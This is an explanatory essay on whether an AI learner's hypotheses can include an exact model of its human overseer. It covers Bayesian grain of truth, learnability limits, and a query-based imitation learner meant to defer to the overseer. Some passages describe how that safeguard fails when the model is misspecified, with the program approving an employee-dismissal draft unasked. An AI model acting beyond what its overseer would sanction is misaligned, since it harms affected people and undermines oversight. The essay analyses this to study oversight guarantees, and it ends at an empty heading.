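# Whether an AI's hypotheses can include the human who oversees it

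## What it means for a learner's hypotheses to include a person

Much AI safety research concerns machines that learn what to do from a human overseer, whose judgements, demonstrations or approval serve as evidence. Mathematical guarantees about learning machines often rest on the assumption that the exact truth is among the possibilities the machine considers at the start. For a machine that learns about an overseer, one of those possibilities must therefore describe the person exactly. Researchers disagree about whether a practical machine could meet that requirement. Some argue that a human is about as complex as the machine, and that any set of possibilities broad enough to include the human is too broad to learn from. A common reply is that a superhuman machine is bigger than the human.

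### Hypotheses, priors and updating

Suppose a program drafts e-mails for a manager, who approves or rejects each draft. The program starts with a *hypothesis class*, the set of descriptions of the manager that it can consider, and a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a weight before any data arrive. In this example, the class has two hypotheses. Under the first, the manager approves short drafts with probability 0.8 and long drafts with probability 0.4. Under the second, these probabilities are swapped. The prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 1/2.

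The program sends a short draft and the manager approves it. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that approval under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The resulting weights are called the *posterior*. The first hypothesis's weight rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 2/3, and then to 0.8 after the manager approves a second short draft.

A learning problem is *realizable* if the exact truth is one of the learner's hypotheses, and *non-realizable* otherwise. A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true hypothesis a weight above zero, and it is *misspecified* if it leaves the truth out. If the manager approves whatever arrives before lunch, both of the program's hypotheses are false. No number of approvals and rejections will add the true one, because Bayes' rule only shifts weight among the hypotheses the program already has.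 The 2025 post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory also rule out starting with every conceivable hypothesis equally likely, so a learner has to begin with a narrower prior.

The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory, where Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who learn to predict one another. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, examined the condition for agents that are part of the world they model, and therefore smaller than it. Vanessa Kosoy, who discussed the work on the podcast AXRP (2021), and her co-author Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for non-realizable problems in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The Alignment Forum's overview page *Infra-Bayesianism* treats misspecification,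 grain of truth and non-realizability as one problem. This is harmless for most purposes, though the three can differ even in the case of a coin.

### What a grain of truth buys

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on the merging of opinions. Two forecasters watch the same stream of data, and each keeps revising a forecast of everything still to come. Measure the gap between them by the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any future event, including events that concern the whole infinite future. Let one forecaster be the learner and let the other be the truth itself. If the learner gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in truth, the gap shrinks to zero with true probability one. (The probabilities have to be of the ordinary, countably additive kind; *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that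 the result does not extend to all others.)

A grain of truth is enough to meet the condition. The learner's overall forecast is a weighted average of its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to any event is at least the weight of the true hypothesis times the true probability of the event. Since that weight is positive, any event with a true probability above zero also gets a probability above zero from the learner. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, applies the theorem in this way to a Bayesian mixture that contains the truth.

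The guarantee has two limits that matter for an overseer. First, it holds only in the long run, and it doesn't specify how long that takes. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two forecasters, one who initially expects a coin to land heads about 11% of the time and one who expects about 89%. Across 80 simulated sequences, the average gap between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, was still 0.489 after 500 flips and 0.299 after 2,000.

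The other limit is that predictions converge only along the policy the learner follows. Suppose the e-mail program has two hypotheses that agree about short drafts and disagree about long ones, and it sends only short drafts. Each response from the manager multiplies both hypotheses' weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes, and the program may stay wrong indefinitely about how the manager would respond to a long draft.

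A Bayesian learner's predictions keep some guarantee even when its hypotheses don't include the truth. A forecaster's *log loss* on an observation is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The learner's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. If a hypothesis has weight 1/1,024, the learner's total loss is at most 10 bits more than that hypothesis's, over any length of time and whether or not the hypothesis is true. Demski and Garrabrant present this bound alongside the problems that can arise when the truth is missing: the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities can be badly calibrated, and estimates of latent variables (quantities that the learner infers but never observes) can be bad. When the learner has an overseer, the latent variable of most interest is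 what that person wants.

The bound also covers only predictions, not actions. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, has a prior over every computable environment, but as Demski and Garrabrant note, the existing proofs that its actions are good still require the added assumption of realizability.

### A coin inside and outside the class

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the loss with a learner that watches coin flips. Each of its hypotheses assigns the coin a fixed bias and treats the flips as independent, and its prior makes all possible biases equally likely. Bayes' rule then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after N flips with k heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(N + 2).

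If the coin has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it, and the post counts the prior as well specified. Strictly, though, this prior has no grain of truth, because it spreads its weight over a continuum and so gives any single bias, including the true one, weight zero. QuantEcon shows that forecasts of the next flip still converge to the truth, but forecasts of the whole future never merge with it, and the gap stays at its maximum of 1. If the true bias is 0.65, the event "the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.65" has a true probability of one, but the learner gives it probability zero at every stage. The problem is realizable and the learner does well on any practical measure, yet the strong theorem does not apply. The same could hold for a person described by continuous quantities.

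If the coin instead alternates strictly between heads and tails, no bias describes the sequence, and the forecast settles at 1/2. The post calls this a reasonable approximation because no hypothesis in the class does better. But the forecast gives no information about the next flip, even though the sequence is easy to predict.

The last case is a sequence whose runs double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability near 2/3 to the outcome whose run has just ended. The table applies Laplace's rule to the first few runs.

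| Run | Forecast for that outcome as the run begins | Flips into the run before the forecast reaches 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tails | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 heads | 0.40 | 1 |
| 8 tails | 0.33 | 3 |
| 16 heads | 0.35 | 5 |
| 32 tails | 0.33 | 11 |
| 64 heads | 0.34 | 21 |

The forecast favors the wrong outcome for about the first third of every run, and the runs keep getting longer. More data do not help, and in one respect they make things worse. The posterior narrows as flips accumulate, so the learner becomes increasingly certain of a bias near 1/3, then of one near 2/3, and back again. This is the endless oscillation on Demski and Garrabrant's list.

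The loss bound still holds. By the end of a long run, the learner has lost about 0.92 bits per flip on average, slightly less than the 1 bit it would have lost by forecasting 1/2 every time. A hypothesis that included the doubling rule would have lost nothing. The bound guarantees only that the learner performs close to the best hypothesis in its class, and here even the best one predicts poorly.

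### Three senses of "complex"

Arguments about whether a hypothesis class can include a person depend on how complex the person is, and "complexity" has at least three meanings here. *Description complexity* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a behaviour. *Computational complexity* is the time and memory needed to compute a hypothesis's predictions. The *richness* of a class is how many distinguishable behaviours it contains. Richness can be measured by the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, or by the VC dimension, which for yes-or-no questions is the size of the largest set of questions that the class can answer in every possible pattern.

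A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gave an example in which these differ. A learner sees graphs (points with lines between some of them), each labeled with a number. Under the class's two hypotheses, the number is either the size of the largest group of points in which every pair is joined by a line, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is.

Both hypotheses have short descriptions, since a few lines of code can try every group of points in turn. Both take a lot of computation to run, because a graph with 100 points has about 10^30 groups and computer scientists know of no method that is fast on all graphs. The class is not rich, since these two hypotheses are its only members. If the learner may choose which graph to ask about, it can tell them apart with one question, by asking about a graph in which every pair of points shares a line. The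 first hypothesis predicts the number of points and the second predicts 1.

Tables of random answers, by contrast, are long to describe but quick to use. There are 1,024 ways to draw lines among five labelled points. A table that gives a random yes or no for each almost certainly has no description much shorter than 1,024 bits, yet running it takes one lookup. If a class contains only that table, there is nothing to learn, but a class of all such tables has a VC dimension of 1,024, and the learner must see all 1,024 answers to be sure of the whole table.

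The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the class as a whole and not on how much computation its members take to run. That is right about identifying the true hypothesis, but the learner may still be unable to use it. A learner that has found out that the number is the size of the largest fully connected group still cannot work out the number for an arbitrary graph of 100 points. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem on a larger scale, where an agent might know the true physics and the starting state of its world but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot describe such an agent, because Bayes' rule requires computing the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data. Kosoy complains, in a remark on AXRP that the post quotes, that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational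 complexity". Someone replied in the comment thread that the graph example was valid but contrived, and that outside such cases, classes that are feasible to learn rarely contain hypotheses that are infeasible to run.

### An exact hypothesis about an overseer

An exact hypothesis about an overseer is a function that takes any complete history of interaction and returns the correct probability of each response the person might give next. The history contains, in order, everything the machine has shown or asked the person and every response, up to the machine's latest output.

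The function has to depend on the history because people tire, learn and remember. A manager may treat the third long draft in a row differently from the first, and every draft differently after catching the program in a mistake. Even with only two kinds of draft and two responses, ten exchanges have 4^10 possible histories, or about a million. Real conversations have too many to list in a table, so the hypothesis has to be a program that computes the probabilities as needed.

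A program counts as exact if it produces the right probabilities, however it computes them, so it need not simulate a brain. The manager's answer may depend on how well she slept, which the machine does not observe. The right probability is then an average over good and bad nights. How much computation an exact hypothesis requires is therefore open to dispute.

In another respect the standard is stricter than it sounds. A complete list of what the manager wants would not meet it, because she sometimes misreads a draft or approves one so she can go home. A program that correctly predicted all her responses could meet it, even without a separate statement of what she wants.

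A hypothesis that is only nearly correct does not count either. Suppose she approves a certain kind of draft 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, and the closest hypothesis puts the figure at 69%. The theorem on merging does not apply to this learner, because the long-run share of approvals will eventually show that the hypothesis is false. In everyday use the error is trivial, adding about one bit of log loss for every 3,000 responses.

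A small average error can include a serious mistake. A hypothesis could be right about every routine message and wrong only about drafts that dismiss an employee, which the manager would never approve unread. If one draft in ten thousand dismisses an employee, the mistake will barely affect the average score.

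## The case that no learnable set of hypotheses includes the overseer

A nearly correct hypothesis does not satisfy the theorem on merging, so the guarantee depends on whether a practical machine's hypothesis class can contain an exact one. Researchers on infra-Bayesianism have given reasons to think it cannot. Kosoy argued on AXRP that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent does, which makes the agent "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Matolcsi, in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, drew the same conclusion about any "equally complex agent", which might include a human overseer. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls the general problem *irreflexivity*, meaning that a learner cannot hold an exact hypothesis about something that takes more computation than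 it does, or about a world that contains it. The agents Demski and Garrabrant discuss, which are smaller than the world they belong to, face the same limit.

These writers mostly discuss the agent itself or the whole world. Applied to an overseer, their case has four premises:

1. Exact prediction of the overseer takes about as much computation as the learner has.
2. A learner cannot run a hypothesis that takes as much computation as the learner itself.
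3. A hypothesis class broad enough to include the overseer also includes nearly every other behaviour of equal complexity.
4. A practical learner cannot learn a class that broad.

If the premises are true, no class of hypotheses that a practical learner can learn includes the overseer. Premises 1 and 2 would be enough to exclude her, because the learner gets no predictions from a hypothesis it cannot run. Premises 3 and 4 would exclude her even if the learner were large enough to run an exact hypothesis about her, so the reply that a superhuman machine is bigger than the human addresses only premises 1 and 2.

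### The cost of running a hypothesis

To apply Bayes' rule, a learner has to compute a probability from every hypothesis after each observation, so the hypotheses share its computing time. Suppose the e-mail program can perform 10^15 operations per response from the manager and has a million hypotheses. Each hypothesis can then use a billion operations on average. If predicting the manager takes 10^15 operations, a hypothesis that does so would leave none for the others. For the same reason, the program cannot run an exact copy of itself as one hypothesis among several.

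Writing such a hypothesis down is not the difficulty, because a program can contain its own complete text. This follows from a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene that Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, calls a "magic trick". Averaging many hypotheses that each take little computation does not help either. As Kosoy pointed out, the average is one more probability distribution, and the learner has to compute it within the same limit on computation.

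Belot, who studies computer programs that learn, reports a 1975 result by Blum and Blum that makes the restriction exact for infinite sequences of bits. One program can generate all the sequences in a class, possibly along with others, if and only if a single limit on computing time covers them all. Such a class always leaves out some computable sequence. One example has as its first bit the opposite of the first bit of the program's first sequence, as its second bit the opposite of the second bit of the second sequence, and so on, so it differs from every sequence the program generates.

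A learner that runs all its hypotheses therefore must leave out some computable behaviours. Whether the overseer's behaviour is among them depends on premise 1, which requires that no program that uses less computation gives the right probabilities. Computer scientists struggle to prove claims of this kind even for simply stated problems, and nobody has proved one for a person.

Irreflexivity also excludes less than it may appear to. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers a predictor called Omega and an agent called Bob. If Omega can model Bob exactly, Bob cannot model Omega exactly, because his model would have to contain an exact model of himself. This prevents two agents from modeling each other perfectly, but it allows one to model the other. The manager has no perfect model of her e-mail program, so this argument does not stop the program from having one of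 her. She is also not a world that contains the program, although she may react to what it sends. A person who does the opposite of whatever the program predicts raises a separate difficulty.

### Telling two functions apart without computing either

The commenter who proposed the graph example accepted that a learner cannot simulate something more complex than itself, but doubted that learning always requires an exact simulation. In the example, the learner must decide whether the number given for each graph is the size of its *maximum clique* (the largest group of points that are all joined to each other) or its *maximum independent set* (the largest group in which no two points are joined). The learner cannot compute either size for every large graph, but it can find out which one the number represents by asking about a single graph in which every pair of points is joined, because it can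 see both sizes of that graph without searching.

The example depends on the learner being free to choose the question. In random graphs of 1,000 points, where a coin toss decides whether a line joins each pair, the maximum clique and the maximum independent set usually both have 15 points. A learner given only such graphs would find it very hard to compute either size, and most of the answers would fit both functions anyway.

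A program could find similarly revealing questions about the manager. Her response to a draft dismissing an employee might show whether she reads her mail before lunch, even if the program cannot compute how she would decide a close case.

The clique example refutes irreflexivity as worded in the post, which says that an agent cannot "specify" a hypothesis more complex than itself. A few lines of code specify either function. The narrower claim still holds that if a learner cannot run a hypothesis, it cannot use it to predict cases in general or apply Bayes' rule to whatever data arrive. This is a serious limit for a machine with an overseer, because most of the manager's responses concern ordinary drafts that nobody designed as tests, and the program needs to predict her response to the next one before sending it.

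### What the designer would have to know

Another participant in the thread accepted the example but called it "mostly immaterial". They thought it "extremely implausible" that a hypothesis class could be at once possible to specify in practice, feasible to learn and exactly true of the real universe. There is much less to model in the overseer than in the universe, but a class that includes her must meet the same three requirements. Classes that meet two of them are easy to name. The table marks the last class as unlearnable, in line with premise 4.

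| Hypothesis class | Can a designer write it down? | Can a practical learner learn it? | Does it include the exact overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simple hypotheses about short and long drafts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only an exact description of this manager | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every program up to a length sufficient for a person | Yes | No | Yes |

Premise 3 is false as stated, because a class containing only the manager includes her and leaves the learner with nothing to learn. But nobody can write that class down, because the designer does not know the manager exactly in advance. Premise 3 depends on the designer's ignorance, an assumption that statements of the argument often omit. The participant who called the example immaterial supplied this assumption in a footnote. People need learning algorithms because they do not know much of what they want the machine to know, and because writing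 in what they do know would take too much labour. The class therefore has to be "extremely broad and mostly uninformative".

With that premise added, the argument depends partly on how much designers know about people. The designer of the e-mail program knows that managers get tired, forget things and do not base their approvals on the digits of pi. The hypothesis class has to include this manager, but it could leave out many equally complex behaviours that no person has ever shown. Premise 3 therefore assumes either that general knowledge about people hardly narrows the class, or that nobody can put that knowledge into usable form. The footnote's point about labour supports the second assumption if someone has to write the knowledge in by hand. The point is weaker if a machine first learns about people from what millions of them have written, although that earlier learning must also start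 from some hypothesis class.

The claim that examples like the clique functions are contrived resembles a theorem about learning from examples. In the standard theory, a class is *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if a learner ends up with only a small error on most training sets. Mathematicians have found PAC learnable classes that no computer program can learn. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (Akbari and Harrison-Trainor, 2025) proves that these exceptions are unnatural in a technical sense, because they depend on an arbitrary numbering of proofs, formulas or programs. Under mild assumptions, such as that a program can list the class, a program can learn every natural class that is PAC learnable. This gives only limited support to the claim about the clique functions, because the theorem allows the program unlimited time, and learning a natural class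 could still take longer than the age of the universe.

### Learnable in the limit, infeasible in practice

Premise 4, the claim that a practical learner cannot learn so broad a class, depends on what counts as learning. Matolcsi uses a definition based on *regret*, which is how much more a policy loses than the best possible policy would in the same environment. A class is learnable if some family of policies has expected regret that approaches zero in every environment in the class as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

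By this definition, even a class of two environments can be impossible to learn. In Matolcsi's example, the agent's first move has permanent consequences. The move that leads to the lowest possible loss forever in one environment leads to the highest possible loss forever in the other, and the agent cannot find out which environment it is in before it moves. The e-mail program would face a *trap* of this kind if one bad first draft could make the manager abandon it for good.

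Some very broad classes, however, are learnable. One consists of environments with a finite number of hidden states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A designer might try to model the manager this way, as a person with a finite memory whom the program can always bring back to an earlier state of mind. A learnable class would then include her.

With unlimited time, that would defeat the argument. But the guarantee applies only in the limit, and even if the manager's state of mind consisted of only 1,000 yes-or-no facts, she would have 2^1000 possible states, or about 10^301. The program also probably could not always restore an earlier state in someone who has lost trust in it. Premise 4 is plausible only as a claim about the data and computing time that a real machine has.

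A learner with enough data may still lack the computing time to use it. The VC dimension of a class determines how many examples a learner needs. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that it does not account for computing time, and that the simplest method of learning goes through every hypothesis in the class. For a finite class, the number of examples needed grows at most with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The class of all programs up to 1,000 bits long therefore needs a manageable number of examples, but it has more than 10^301 members, far too many for any machine to try.

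Even a broad class of hypotheses may not be good enough if it leaves out the overseer. Matolcsi gives an example in which an agent has two actions, one of which always leads to a greater loss than the other. Under all its hypotheses, each observation depends only on the agent's latest action and on chance. The agent chooses the worse action for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis in the class, the pattern almost certainly breaks early, so expected regret is very low. But in a world where the observations always alternate, the agent takes the worse action forever.

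Even if the designer enlarges the class to cover alternating sequences, a policy can still fail in the same way on some other regular sequence, such as one that marks the numbers not divisible by any square above 1. Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived and leaves open whether ordinary training would produce such a policy. The example still shows that low regret within a class guarantees nothing about an overseer outside that class.

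### What a general predictor must contain

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, worked out how complex a predictor must be to learn a broad set of sequences. The setting is simple: a program reads a sequence of bits and predicts the next bit. It has unlimited time and memory, but it must give an answer for every string of bits it could see. It *learns to predict* a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point on. Complexity here means description complexity, which for a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

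Legg's main theorem is that any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant that is the same for all predictors and all n. For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the earlier bits. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. The predictor gets every bit wrong, so it never learns the sequence. If it learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n, and the predictor's own complexity cannot be much below n.

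The bound is nearly exact. For every n, Legg constructed a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n and whose own complexity exceeds n by only about twice the logarithm of n. The predictor stores the number of programs up to n bits long that generate endless sequences. It runs all programs up to n bits long in parallel until that number of them have produced enough bits, then predicts using one whose output matches the data. For n = 1,000, the simplest predictor that learns every such sequence has a complexity between 1,000 and about 1,021 bits, apart from constants.

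The theorem also holds for computing time in place of description length, because reversing a bit takes almost no time. A predictor that learns every sequence a program can generate within a given time per bit must itself take about that long per bit. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) discussed these results alongside the guarantees for Bayesian learners. They wrote that it is natural to consider very large hypothesis classes because those guarantees hold only in realizable problems. But they concluded that no general learning algorithm that a computer can run can learn all computable data.

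This supports the claim that a broader set of hypotheses takes more resources, but the theorem concerns *all* sequences up to a given complexity, and the overseer is only one source of data. Legg also proved that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however long and irregular its beginning. Similarly, if a manager made eccentric decisions for a year and approved everything afterwards, a program that always predicted approval would learn to predict her, however complicated her earlier decisions were.

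Another of Legg's results applies to people more generally. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n bits some program can generate, from some point on, in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the sequence so far. Suppose the manager's yes-or-no responses to a fixed series of drafts were deterministic, and a program could reproduce them using 10^25 operations per response. The total number of operations would fall below 2^n after about 90 responses, so the predictor would eventually learn to predict her responses.

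A predictor of the overseer therefore need not have a long description. But after 100 responses, the short predictor could need as many as 2^202 steps, or about 6 × 10^60, to make its next prediction. If an exact hypothesis about her is out of reach, the reason is more likely to be computing time than description length.

### Functions that are quick to run but infeasible to learn

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant (1989) showed that if certain ciphers are secure, learners with limited computing time cannot learn some functions that are quick to compute.

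In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message, but only someone with the private key can decrypt it. A person without the key can still produce any number of training examples by encrypting random bits and recording each encrypted text with its original bit. Decryption is quick for anyone who has the key, and a small circuit (a network of simple logic gates) can do it. An efficient method for learning every small circuit from examples would therefore also learn to decrypt new messages without the key, so no such method exists if the cipher is secure.

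Kearns and Valiant extended the result to simpler classes of function, including Boolean formulas and finite automata. Under their assumptions, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing across the whole class. Using a different kind of hypothesis would not help, because any hypothesis that predicted the bits would break the cipher. More data would not help either. Because there are only so many circuits of a given size, a moderate number of examples is enough to rule out nearly all those that would often be wrong, but the learner still has no fast way to find one that fits.

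In the clique example, the learner could identify a function that it was unable to compute. Here the learner cannot identify the function, even though anyone with the key can compute it almost instantly. The commenter was therefore right that how much computation it takes to run individual hypotheses does not determine how hard a class is to learn.

These results firmly support premise 4 if the class is broad enough. For example, a manager with a laptop could follow the rule of approving a draft only if a code at the bottom decrypts to "yes" under her secret key. A class that covered everything a person could do with an ordinary computer would include one such manager for every possible key, and no efficient learner could learn that class if the cipher is secure.

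Real managers presumably don't behave this way. As with Legg's theorem, the difficulty is in handling the whole class, and may not arise with the person the learner meets. An efficient method could fail on managers with secret keys and still succeed on ordinary ones. But to guarantee that success through realizability, a designer would need a class that describes ordinary managers exactly and leaves out the ones with keys, and nobody has shown how to write one down.

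## The case that a larger learner can include a smaller human

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen (2021) rejected that argument's first premise, that predicting the overseer exactly takes about as much computation as the learner has. His post introduced a program that learns to imitate a person, called the demonstrator, who here is also the overseer. The program's guarantees assume that its hypotheses include a correct model of the demonstrator. Cohen did not see size as an obstacle to this, because the imitator "can just be bigger than the demonstrator that it's modeling".

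Suppose the e-mail program now handles some of the manager's approvals. Employees send it drafts, and it either approves or rejects each one as she would or passes it to her. Its hypotheses only have to describe how she decides. They get the drafts and the consequences of each decision from the history, so the program doesn't have to model the employees or the rest of the world. A learner that predicts only one person therefore avoids the difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant described for agents smaller than their world.

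### Leaving the computer out of the model

Cohen added that in theory even a learner that had to model the whole world would face no great problem. An exact model of the world would seem to have to include the computer the learner runs on. Cohen compared a description of the actual world with a description of only the world outside the computer. As long as the computer's walls do not break, both give the same probabilities for everything the learner observes, so a Bayesian learner can treat either as the truth. The description of the outside world takes the learner's outputs as given instead of working them out, so it need not contain a copy of the learner.

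In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argued that any agent that chooses between actions needs a function that takes a possible action and returns its consequences, even for actions it will never take. The real world has no inputs or outputs, but they thought an agent has to model its actions as inputs in order to choose, so doing this is not a philosophical mistake. They also thought a computation was unlikely to accidentally affect the outside world before it produces its output, because engineers take great care to make computers follow their specifications.

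Leaving out the computer removes the self-reference but saves very little computation. The world outside one computer still contains all the other computers and everyone who uses them, so no learner could run an exact model of it. The second description also gives no predictions for what happens if the walls break, for example if a technician alters the program's memory. Cohen's claim about size does not depend on the side argument if the learner has only one person to predict.

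### How the imitator decides

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described the imitator in full in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Earlier theorems about imitation covered only settings that restart, such as driving with a new car after every crash. Cohen and his co-authors wanted a guarantee for settings that never restart, such as a sales representative's relationship with a client.

The program begins with a finite or countable class of hypotheses about the person, each with a positive prior weight. It then takes four steps for every draft:

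1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the decisions that the manager made herself. The program's own decisions are no evidence about her.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps the leading ones. A hypothesis stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it.
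4. If these probabilities add up to less than one, it uses the remainder as the probability of a query, in which the manager decides.

Suppose four hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The second hypothesis stays, because 0.3 is a third of 0.9. The third drops out, because 0.08 is about 8% of 0.98, and the fourth drops out too. The two remaining hypotheses give different probabilities for the next draft.

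| | Approve | Reject | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| What the program does | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the first hypothesis is exactly right, the manager approves 70% of such drafts when the program passes them to her. The overall probability of approval is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64, and the probability of rejection is 0.36. Each is at most 1.2 times what it would be if she made every decision. In general, as long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the program is never more likely to take an action by itself than she would be, so it never takes an action that she would never take.

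This protection disappears if the true hypothesis is missing. Suppose she would never approve the draft unread because it dismisses an employee, but both leading hypotheses treat it like any other draft. The program then approves it half the time without asking her. It asks her when the leading hypotheses differ, but an error they all share does not trigger a query.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agency, where the program learned to recommend restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consisted of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and choice, the probability of a yes was 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the program had 3^12 (531,441) hypotheses. A client left once the recommendations fitted some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own.

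In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the program made about 487 queries on average and no client left. Clients needed a recommendation in about three-eighths of the time steps, so the program handled roughly 96% of requests by itself. It was very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading hypotheses gave one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the program used the lowest. But the simulation guaranteed that one of the 531,441 hypotheses was exactly true, which nobody can guarantee for a real travel agent.

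### What the theorems promise

All the theorems in the paper depend on its first assumption, realizability. One theorem shows that a true hypothesis with prior weight w stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, that probability is at least 99%.

Another theorem limits the queries. If θ_t is the probability of a query at step t and A is the number of possible actions, then the expected value of the sum θ_0³ + θ_1³ + θ_2³ + … is at most

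A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because the sum is finite, the probability of a query must approach zero, although the queries may never stop. For example, a query probability of 1/√t would satisfy such a bound. The program would then make about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

The main theorem concerns events that would be unlikely if the overseer made every decision. Let p be the probability that such an event would then have during the first t steps. Let s be the limit on queries above, and let x stand for t²s/(27p). With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens while the true hypothesis stays among the leading ones is at most

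t²s / [log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3))]³.

This limit approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, 1,000 steps and the values of w and α given above, t²s is about 5 × 10^25. The limit then rules something out only if it falls below 1, which requires p to be smaller than one in 10^100,000,000. In practice, that covers only things the overseer would never do. The theorem also assumes that nobody, including the overseer, reacts differently depending on whether she or the program made a decision.

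The proofs probably understate how well the method works. For the travel agency, if all hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is above 10^50, yet the program made only about 487 queries. In his post, Cohen wrote that he and his co-authors thought the bounds could be much tighter.

Tighter bounds would still depend on w. If the class leaves out the manager, w is zero and the theorems give no guarantee. The guarantees are very weak when w is positive but tiny, and one commenter on the post objected that a real person's w would be so small that the number of queries might be unacceptably high. Cohen and colleagues admitted that realizability is often infeasible, because a computational model of a person will never match the person perfectly. They thought it plausible that the imitator would rarely cause certain bad events if the best approximation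 in its class rarely did, but they left that for others to investigate.

In theory, the designer can use a very broad class. The paper's example contains every program whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the history, and gives longer programs less prior weight. If any program can predict the manager exactly using a fixed number of operations per draft, this class includes it. Because running time is limited, a computer could, in principle, run the imitator.

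### Running one hypothesis or searching for it

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the answer. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published the report, he judged it "more likely than not" that 10^15 operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. This estimate is for human abilities in general. Predicting the exact probabilities of one person's responses could take more computation, because it must reproduce her quirks, or less, because it covers only some of what she does.

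If a very large training run uses about 10^27 operations, the same computation could run a hypothesis the size of Carlsmith's estimate for about 32,000 years. On these figures, a learner can easily be bigger than a human, and the first premise is false unless exact prediction takes far more computation than the brain does.

The learner also has to find the right hypothesis, and the same budget is small for that search. If it can test a candidate by running it for one second, it can test 10^12 candidates, roughly the number of 40-bit strings. The table shows that the 40-bit figure changes little if Carlsmith's estimate is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

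| Operations per second for one hypothesis | How long the budget could run it | Candidates it could test for a second each | Length of an exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.2 million years | 10^14 | About 47 bits |
| 10^15 | 32,000 years | 10^12 | About 40 bits |
| 10^17 | 320 years | 10^10 | About 33 bits |

Every extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Since 2^20 is about a million, a learner with a million times as much computation can search only about 20 bits further, and 20 bits store two or three letters of ordinary text. Suppose a designer knew everything about the manager except 200 bits, enough to store 25 letters. About 1.6 × 10^60 candidates would remain, and testing them all would take more than 10^48 training runs of this size.

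The imitator has to find good hypotheses as well as run them. Running the thousand leading hypotheses takes only a thousand times as much computation as running one, which a bigger learner can manage. But the simplest way to find them is to run every program up to at least the length of the exact hypothesis about the manager. Cohen's reply therefore deals with the computation needed to run a hypothesis about the manager, but leaves the amount needed for an exhaustive search almost unchanged.

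The travel agency example shows that a learner can sometimes cover a large class of hypotheses without searching it exhaustively. Each client's preferences on each choice were independent of the others, so the program could keep a separate posterior for each of the 12 probabilities. Each probability had three possible values, so the program covered all 531,441 hypotheses by tracking only 36 numbers. If people's dispositions had a similar structure, and designers knew what it was, a learner could search a very large class quickly. But a manager's decisions about dismissals, budgets and holidays may change together after one bad quarter, and separate posteriors would not capture that.

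### Learning without an exhaustive search

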